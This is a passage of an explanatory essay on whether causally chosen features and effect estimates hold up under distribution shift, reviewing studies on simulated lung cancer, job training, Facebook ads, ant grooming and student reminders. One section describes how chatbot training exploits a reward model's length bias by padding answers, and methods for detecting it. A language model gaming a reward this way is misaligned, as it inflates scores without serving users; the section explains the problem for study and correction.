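Pichler and Hartig tested whether predictions stay more accurate after correlations change if the features are chosen on causal grounds. In their simulation, lack of money affects both smoking and diet, and lung volume is a collider. They trained a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on a simulated observational study, once with smoking, diet and lung volume as features and once with only smoking and diet, as backdoor adjustment requires. Each model then predicted lung cancer in a second observational study and in a simulated randomised trial. Participants in the trial received financial support and treatment for their lung volume, which broke the links between these variables and smoking.

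In the second observational study, the models with all three features predicted slightly better than those with only smoking and diet, but in the trial they predicted worse.

The earlier collider example shows why the order can reverse. There, x has an effect of 1 on the outcome y, and both affect c. The best prediction from x and c is c/2, which does not depend on x. Suppose a trial sets c at random, with the same variance as before.

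| Prediction | Squared error, observational data | Squared error, trial |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| c/2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.625 | 1.625 |

With only smoking and diet as features, the random forest did worse in the trial than the network and the boosted trees, which fits its tendency to mix up the two effects. But with lung volume included, it did better than both. Pichler and Hartig attribute this to chance, saying the forest's spillover happened to offset some of the collider bias.

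The last row of the table suggests it may not be only chance. A forest hides features at random, so it can't rely entirely on lung volume, and its predictions worsen less when lung volume stops being informative. Averaging the two predictions has a similar effect. The average is a little worse than c/2 on observational data but much better in the trial. One simulation can't show how often real forests benefit this way.

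The simulation shows that causally chosen features can predict better after a shift, but its design nearly guaranteed that result, because the trial broke the association that only the full models used. After another kind of shift, the full models could have predicted better. In the small example, the squared error of c/2 stays at 0.5 however the distribution of x changes, as long as c still responds to x and y in the same way. A model can therefore pass a test on a very different population while giving x an effect of zero instead of 1.

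### Sixteen real prediction tasks

Tests on real data have given the opposite result. In the 2024 conference paper *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared feature sets on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several *domains*, or groups, such as people of different races or patients from different sources. They trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

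They sorted the features by reading the research on each outcome. For diabetes, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. Obesity, diet and exercise were only "arguably causal", because people with diabetes often change their habits or gain weight during treatment. High blood pressure and heart disease were *anti-causal*, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

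Models with all the features were more accurate than models with only causal features in every task, in both the original and the new domains. They also didn't lose more accuracy when moved to a new domain. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in new domains. Neither training methods that look for stable causal relationships nor algorithms that try to discover causes from data did better than ordinary models with causal features. The results held when Nastl and Hardt reclassified single features.

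The comparison is partly one between many features and few:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

A model that predicts death in hospital from five features lacks most of what doctors know about a patient. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal feature sets conservatively and accept that they may have left out real causes. The larger sets of arguably causal features did better than the causal sets, but no better than using all the features.

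Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory that a model of the outcome's direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when the features can change by any amount. That result requires data on all the direct causes and a causal mechanism that is the same everywhere, and they doubt that data like theirs meet these conditions. Even when the conditions hold, a model with a better worst case can do worse under the moderate changes that occur in practice.

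Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had lost by the largest margins. They compared how much each feature's relationship with the outcome had changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were in features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while the relationships for many non-causal features had hardly changed. A true causal mechanism should be stable, so they conclude that some labels were wrong or that confounders were missing. Either would explain why the causal models did badly, although three tasks chosen for their large gaps may not represent all 16.

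They also ran a simulation in which one feature had a stable relationship with the outcome, while the contribution of the others was multiplied by a number s, which was 1 in training. The model with all features predicted best when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but the model with only the stable feature predicted best when s became −1.

It is easy to work out where the lead changes hands. If the features are independent and the unstable ones contribute variance v in training, then

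excess error with all features = (1 − s)² × v

excess error with the stable feature alone = s² × v.

The two are equal at s = 0.5, so using every feature is better as long as the unstable relationships keep more than half their strength. The simulated outcome depends directly on the features that Machlanski and colleagues call non-causal, so the comparison is between stable and unstable features rather than causal and non-causal ones. A non-causal feature can be stable, as when a symptom reliably predicts a disease for decades without causing it.

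### How large a shift has to be

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through an example that makes room for both results. They model skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms:

cancer = cause 1 + cause 2 + noise

symptom A = cancer + noise

symptom B = cancer + noise.

Each noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the average of each cause rises by t, and symptom A is higher by t for the same severity of cancer. The relationship between symptom B and cancer does not change.

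A model with all four features can use three equally accurate estimates of the outcome: the sum of the causes, symptom A and symptom B. Averaging them reduces the squared error from 1 to 1/3. In the new population, symptom A is too high by t, so the average is too high by t/3 and the squared error becomes 1/3 + t²/9. The change in the causes doesn't add to the error, because their effect on cancer is the same.

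| Shift t | All features | Causes and symptom B | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 1 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, the causes and symptom B together are best. The causes alone are never best, and they beat the full model only when t exceeds about 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. To choose the best set of features, an analyst therefore needs to know which symptoms will keep their relationship with the disease, as well as which features are causes.

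Data from several existing populations may not reveal this. If the training populations differ only in the average of cause 1, a standard method for finding features with a stable relationship across populations would identify only cause 1, and a model using cause 1 alone does badly when cause 2 shifts. The analyst also could not discover the problem with symptom A by comparing those populations, because the symptom's relationship with cancer was the same in all of them.

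A few labelled cases from the new population can help in choosing between two candidate models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to choose reliably is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the difference between the models' errors, and that no algorithm can choose reliably with far fewer. A large shift makes that difference large, so a handful of cases may be enough. When the models are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one adds little error. In the skin-cancer example, their procedure still made noticeable mistakes at medium shifts with four labelled cases, and much smaller ones with eight.

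The theory covers linear models, but real systems can be more complicated. Kostin and colleagues also tested their method on the activity of ten genes, where there are many hidden confounders. No set of features passed the standard test for stability across populations, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets.

### Feature sets recovered from data

Even without a shift, algorithms that recover causal structure from data often fail to improve prediction. Wan and colleagues studied this in 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 1,000 cases and 40 to 1,000 features. They first gave each learner the true Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. This reduced the typical prediction error by 35% for ridge regression and 12% for TabPFN, but by only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for the lasso, both of which already ignore many useless features.

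Three algorithms then estimated the boundary from the data. One could not finish within the computing budget at 100 features, and the other two reached their limit at about 200, but the true boundary helped most in larger problems. With 200 features, the feature sets from the better algorithm beat the full set in 99% of tasks for ridge but only 37% for TabPFN. For the other algorithm, the figures were 58% and 1%.

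Wan and colleagues attribute much of this to the fact that keeping a useless feature usually increases error much less than leaving out a useful one. In the smoking and diet example with 1,000 cases, keeping diet unnecessarily would raise the squared error by about 0.00009, while leaving out smoking and relying on diet would raise it by 0.19, about 2,000 times as much. The algorithms tend to be cautious about including features, so they often leave out useful ones. This may also partly explain why the short causal lists did badly in the 16 real tasks.

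These simulations can't show whether causal features predict better after a shift, because the training and test data came from the same distribution. The Markov boundary is also not a set of causes, because it can include colliders such as lung volume.

### Reconciling the simulation with the real tasks

The lung-cancer simulation and the 16 real tasks probably gave different results because the data shifted in different ways. The simulated trial completely removed the link between lung volume and smoking, which favours causal features. In the real tasks, many non-causal relationships seem to have still held in the new domain, while some supposedly causal ones changed.

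Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changes between domains, then predicting which set of features will perform better before they compare the models. If full models performed better where the non-causal relationships mostly held and worse where they broke down, the same rule would explain both results. This test would need real datasets with large changes in known variables, such as records from before and after a hospital changes who gets a particular test. Nastl and Hardt argue that the burden is on supporters of causal methods to find such datasets. Kostin and colleagues used data from a light tunnel, a physical device in which experimenters had changed specific parts, but this setting is very different from a hospital.

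Resolving the dispute about prediction would not show which models estimate effects correctly. The skin-cancer model that includes the causes and symptom B predicts well at every shift in the table, but it gives each cause a coefficient of 0.5 when the true effect is 1. A health ministry should not trust a full model's coefficients as estimates of effects just because the model predicts well in new domains.

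### Reward models and the length of answers

Chatbot developers face a version of this problem in which their own training causes the shift. A *reward model* learns to score a language model's answers from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Better answers are often longer because they explain more, so quality and length are correlated in the reward model's training pairs.

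Suppose the differences in quality and length within a pair of responses have a correlation of 0.7. People care only about quality, but they judge it inconsistently, so even a perfect reward model agrees with them on just 75% of new pairs. A reward model that gives quality a weight of 0.7 and length a weight of 0.3 would agree on 74.2% (if the differences and the noise are normally distributed), so held-out accuracy would hardly distinguish the two models.

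The error matters when answers are trained against the flawed score, because padding an answer by three standard deviations of length raises its score by 0.9, as much as a real improvement of 1.3 standard deviations in quality. Padding is usually easier than improving, so training can make answers long for their quality, which breaks the old correlation between length and quality. Data from a new hospital may or may not differ from the old data in the direction of a model's errors, but optimisation tends to shift answers in that direction because it rewards overrated ones.

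Developers can look for the problem earlier by editing a text in one respect and seeing how the score changes. D'Amour and colleagues did this with models that rate how similar two sentences are, built on BERT, an early Google language model. They trained BERT from scratch five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models. All 100 models' ratings correlated about equally well with human ratings, between 0.87 and 0.90.

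They then compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The difference between the two ratings measures how strongly a model associates the profession with women. They correlated this difference with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so models with nearly the same accuracy relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. Accuracy was at most weakly related to this reliance, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

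Lengthening an answer is harder to do cleanly than swapping one word, because a language model asked to lengthen it may also correct the spelling and change the tone. RATE, a method that Reber and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose the longer version of an answer scores 0.5 more than the original, with 0.3 due to length and 0.2 to tidier writing. A developer then has the model shorten the longer version again. Both rewritten versions are tidy, so their scores differ by 0.3, the effect of length alone. This works only if the side effects of rewriting add the same amount to both scores.

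Crome, a training method that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2025, adds edited answers to a reward model's training data. Some pairs of answers differ in one real aspect of quality, and the better answer is labeled as such. Pairs that differ mainly in superficial ways are labeled as ties. Quality and style therefore vary separately in these examples, which is rare in ordinary preference data.

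Edits to an answer show what the reward model responds to, but not what people prefer. Some readers want a fuller answer, so a positive effect of length on the score is not always a mistake. To find out how much of the length effect is a mistake, developers would have to show people the long and short versions and ask which they prefer.

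## Comparisons with randomised experiments

A randomised experiment measures an effect directly, whereas a test on a second population exposes an error only if the correlations there differ in the right way. Suppose the health ministry tosses a coin for each of 10,000 people and offers a diet programme to those who get heads. The toss doesn't depend on anybody's smoking, income or genes, so apart from chance differences the two groups are alike in everything, including things nobody has recorded. The difference between their average outcomes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the offer's effect.

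Random assignment makes the correlation ρ zero on average, so it removes the biases caused by a missing confounder, a badly measured confounder and a penalty on the controls.

An experiment covers only the treatment that researchers randomised and the people who took part, so they can use it to check one effect in a model but not the rest. They can also use it to test a method for estimating effects. To do this, they set aside the randomised control group and use the method to compare the treated people with some other group, as an analyst without an experiment would have to. They then check whether the result matches the experimental estimate.

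### The job-training data

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986. An American programme for people with very poor job prospects had randomly chosen who would get up to 12 months of training. Among the men in LaLonde's sample, training raised 1978 earnings by $886. He then replaced the control group with men from national surveys and estimated the effect again using the regression methods of the time. Many of these estimates were large and negative.

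The men in the surveys earned much more to begin with, averaging about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with about $3,000 for the men in the experiment. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, add that tests of how well each regression fitted the data were little help in choosing one that agreed with the experiment.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with nine methods of adjustment, including random forests and double machine learning. They used a popular subset of the data with 185 trained men, for whom the experimental effect is $1,794. Comparing these men with one of the surveys without adjustment gives −$8,497. After adjustment, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came close to the benchmark. When Imbens and Xu dropped men who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates were even closer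 together and centred on $1,911, the benchmark for the remaining men.

However, the same methods failed a simple check when Imbens and Xu used them to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before these men had been trained. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave estimates close to zero. With the survey men as the comparison group, every method gave a large negative effect. The trained men therefore differed from the survey men in some way that the remaining variables, such as age, schooling and 1974 earnings, did not capture.

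The close match for 1978 was probably partly luck. With the other survey, the trimmed estimates were all negative, but they were too imprecise to rule out the experimental effect of $306. Modern methods also gave mostly negative estimates in LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974. Making the two groups comparable on the recorded variables brings the methods' estimates closer together, but those estimates can still be wrong.

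Effects for particular kinds of men were harder to recover than the average. In the popular subset, before trimming, a causal forest trained on the experiment estimated effects between −$236 and $3,817. With the survey controls, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, though their average was close to the benchmark.

### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde had data on a few hundred trained men and a handful of variables. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether richer data would solve the problem, using 663 advertising experiments at Facebook with more than 5,000 features for each user. The features included age, interests, recent activity, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the ad.

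In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's audience into a test group and a control group. If the ad won the auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. Some people in the test group never saw the ad either, because they didn't visit the site or because other advertisers outbid this one. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad.

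Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group to imitate an ordinary campaign. They compared users in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't. They tried to adjust for the differences between them using either double machine learning or matching, which compares users with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. Both methods used deep neural networks for the supporting predictions.

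The results are in terms of *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

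Double machine learning overstated the median lift about threefold for early and middle steps and nearly fivefold for final steps. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) found similar errors in a smaller set of 15 Facebook experiments. In half of them, every method was off by a factor of three.

When effects are small, a slight error in estimating how many people would have bought the product without seeing the ad can cause a large error in lift. Suppose 1.05% of the people who saw an ad bought the product and 1% would have bought it anyway, a lift of 5%. An analyst who estimated the second figure at 0.85% would report a lift of 24%. Double machine learning still came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the bias in more than half of them.

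Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure more to missing data than to the models. Every time somebody opens Facebook, an auction decides which ads appear. The result depends on the rival bids at that moment and on constantly updated predictions about the user. Platforms don't usually keep these details, because storing them for billions of auctions would be very expensive. Facebook had logged most of the 5,000 features only once, before the campaign started. Anything those features missed that made ads more likely to reach people who were about to buy anyway remained a confounder.

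This explanation fits the results better than spillover caused by training does. Double machine learning removes most of the bias that penalties create, provided the supporting predictions are good, and the median experiment had more than seven million users. The estimated lifts were also mostly too high, as expected when an auction favours likely buyers. Better predictions of who would buy did not consistently go with smaller errors in the lift, but they did reduce the bias in Weckstein and colleagues' simulations, where the learners had every confounder.

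The study can't fully separate the two causes, though. Matching and double machine learning had the same features and gave very different answers, so the method mattered too. Gordon and colleagues also say that their networks did not distinguish well enough between people who had and hadn't seen the ad, which could leave in some confounding that the features did contain. (All three researchers worked for Facebook or its parent company, two of them part-time to get access to the data, and Facebook supplies advertisers with the kind of experiment that they recommend.)

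More recent work is consistent with these results but does not repeat them on the same scale. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) warns that models trained only on observational data can predict precisely and still give biased ad effects, but it offers this as a reason for Amazon's use of randomised experiments, not as a new comparison. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) comes closer to testing for bias from training. It uses people or other units unaffected by a new policy to predict what would have happened without the policy, and checks the results against six large experiments. Learning methods that accept bias in return for lower variance distorted some of the estimated effects enough to affect the conclusions, and the paper proposes corrections.

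### Accurate classifiers and ant grooming

Random assignment protects an estimate only if researchers measure the outcome equally well in both groups. In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) studied an experiment in which biologists put one of two kinds of particle, chosen at random, on a garden ant and filmed it with two nestmates to see how much they groomed it. Labelling 44 ten-minute videos by hand is slow, so the researchers trained classifiers on some of the videos to label the rest.

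They compared 6,480 models with the experts' labels. Many were very accurate, but even when balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on frames with and without grooming) was above 95%, the estimated effect of the particles was up to 50% too high or too low.

The size of the error depends on how the mistakes are divided between the two groups:

bias of the effect = average error with particle A − average error with particle B.

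Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames with particle A and 15% with particle B, so the true effect is 5 percentage points. Two classifiers each miss grooming in 4% of all frames and make no other errors, so both are 96% accurate. The first misses grooming equally often for both particles and gives 16% and 11%, so the estimated effect is still 5 points. The second misses grooming only in the videos with particle A. If the groups are equally large, it gives 12% and 15%, and the estimated effect has the wrong sign.

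This isn't causal spillover, because no feature's effect is being attributed to a correlated feature. But an accurate model can still give a biased effect for much the same reason. A test score measures the overall error and doesn't show whether the errors are correlated with the treatment.

Cadei and colleagues traced some of the bias to ordinary choices in the analysis. Models did worse when the labelled videos came only from certain camera positions or batches, especially when few videos were labelled. Rounding each prediction to "grooming" or "no grooming" also increased the bias. For example, if the true probability of grooming is 0.4 in every frame with one particle and 0.2 in every frame with the other, rounding turns both into zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

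Choosing a model by the bias in its effect estimate on a small set of labelled videos worked better than choosing it by accuracy. In the most realistic setting, the most accurate model on those videos underestimated the effect by 18%, compared with 11% for the model with the least biased estimate.

A 2025 sequel, *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* by Cadei, Demirel and colleagues, gives a condition that guarantees an unbiased effect estimate, called *conditional calibration*. The classifier's errors must average zero within each treatment group, and within each combination of any other variables that the analysis adjusts for. A less accurate classifier can therefore meet the condition when a more accurate one does not.

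They then trained a model on a second ant experiment, with different particles and poorer video, and reweighted the training examples so that the model would rely less on irrelevant cues. The model gave a valid estimate for the original experiment without using any human labels from it. This approach assumes that footage that looks the same shows the same behaviour in both experiments. Researchers with a new experiment would still have to label part of it to check the model's calibration.

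### Decisions based on biased effects

Making the right decision often doesn't require an accurate estimate. The (0.7, 0.3) model of smoking and diet was wrong about both effects, but it would have led the ministry to the right campaign. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) make this argument in general in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*. Suppose a company should offer a discount to any customer whose chance of buying would rise by more than 1 percentage point, and the true effect on one customer is 2 points. A model that estimates 10 points would correctly lead the company to offer the discount, while a model that estimates 0.9 points would lead it to withhold the discount, even though its estimate is far more accurate.

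A biased estimate can lead to the right decision more often than an unbiased one. Suppose the true effect for a customer is 2 points and the company should act if the effect is above 1 point. A small experiment might give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 points, which would be above the threshold 69% of the time. A model trained on many ordinary sales records might give estimates that average 1.5 points because of confounding, but with a standard error of only 0.25. It would lead to the right decision 98% of the time. If the confounding were a bit worse and the average were 0.9, the model would be right only about a third of the time, and more data would make it right less often. Without an experiment, the company can't tell which situation it is in.

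Experiments on Facebook ads provide some evidence that a measure can predict effects poorly and still usually lead to the same decision as an experiment. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) used 2,226 experiments to train a model that predicts a whole campaign's effect from its characteristics. For campaigns the model hadn't seen, it predicted extra conversions per dollar with an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.19 for a standard industry measure that credits the last ad a customer clicked in the previous seven days. Yet the industry measure led to a different decision from the experiment in only 12% to 20% of campaigns, compared with 8% to 12% for the new model.

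Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a company may not need to model effects at all. Their example uses data from Criteo, an advertising firm that had randomly targeted 85% of about 14 million users with ads. One decision tree estimated the ad's effect on each user. An ordinary tree, trained only on the other 15%, predicted who would buy without seeing the ad. Targeting the likeliest buyers brought in at least as many extra purchases, at any given cost, as targeting the users with the largest estimated effects. This can happen when effects are small and hard to estimate but tend to be larger for people who are already likely to buy.

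### Who should get a reminder?

Public services commonly follow the opposite rule and give help to the people with the worst predicted outcomes. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested this rule with experiments on more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university and its partner texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied on time by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%.

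The researchers then used the experiment to estimate how much of that gain the university could have kept by sending reminders to only half of the students. To decide whether a student would be in that half, they always used models trained on other students.

| Students who get a reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
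| The half with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simple model based on their predicted chance of applying | 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need help most worked worse than choosing students at random, probably because many of them were too far from applying for a text message to make a difference. Sending reminders to the students most likely to apply worked well, and for large groups it worked better than using the causal forest to choose. The predictions therefore contained useful information about the effects, but only the experiment showed that the natural guess about how to use them was backwards.

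The simple model in the last row assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of applying (the logarithm of the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying). If it adds 0.3, a 50% chance of applying rises to 57%, while a 5% chance rises only to 6.6%. Under this assumption, researchers need to estimate only one effect from the experiment instead of a separate one for each kind of student. The 95% intervals for the last two rows overlap (60% to 77% and 67% to 84%), so the simple model's advantage over the forest is less certain than the failure of the least-likely rule.

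The causal forest is also an example of a biased model that ranks people usefully. It exaggerated how much effects differed between students. In 2017, when it used information available before the semester, a 10-point difference in predicted effects corresponded to an actual difference of about 7.6 points. Athey and colleagues therefore used its estimates to decide which students to prioritise and measured the gain separately.

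Predicting outcomes more accurately doesn't make the least-likely rule safe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes 2003 work by Black and colleagues on unemployment benefits. They predicted the length of people's benefit claims more accurately than earlier models, but the predicted length was generally unrelated to the effect of the help offered.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) looks at five randomised trials in other settings: grants to very poor families in India, the job-training programme that LaLonde studied, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people with worse expected outcomes did gain more on average, but the effects varied a lot among people at the same risk.

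They also tested whether biased effect estimates are better than predictions of risk for choosing whom to treat. To imitate confounding, they removed treated people who had done especially well and untreated people who had done especially badly from the data. Targeting by estimated effect still usually beat targeting by risk, even with fairly severe confounding, and often even when the policymaker gave extra weight to helping the worst off.

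That result supports Fernández-Loría and Provost, but it depends heavily on Sharma and Wilder having given the model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate a future in which researchers can estimate individual effects accurately. When the model had only the features recorded in the trials, its estimates were mostly too poor to give this advantage. The study also tested only one kind of confounding, which was artificial, and a different kind could change the ranking more.

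*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) proposes that an organisation with a good predictive score keep it and use a small experiment to correct it, much as the simple model did for the student reminders. If the score is informative about who responds more, and experimental data are scarce, this can work better than training a causal model from scratch. The best correction depends on the decision. A company choosing the top tenth of its customers needs to rank them correctly, but to decide whether a discount pays for itself, it also needs the size of the effect.
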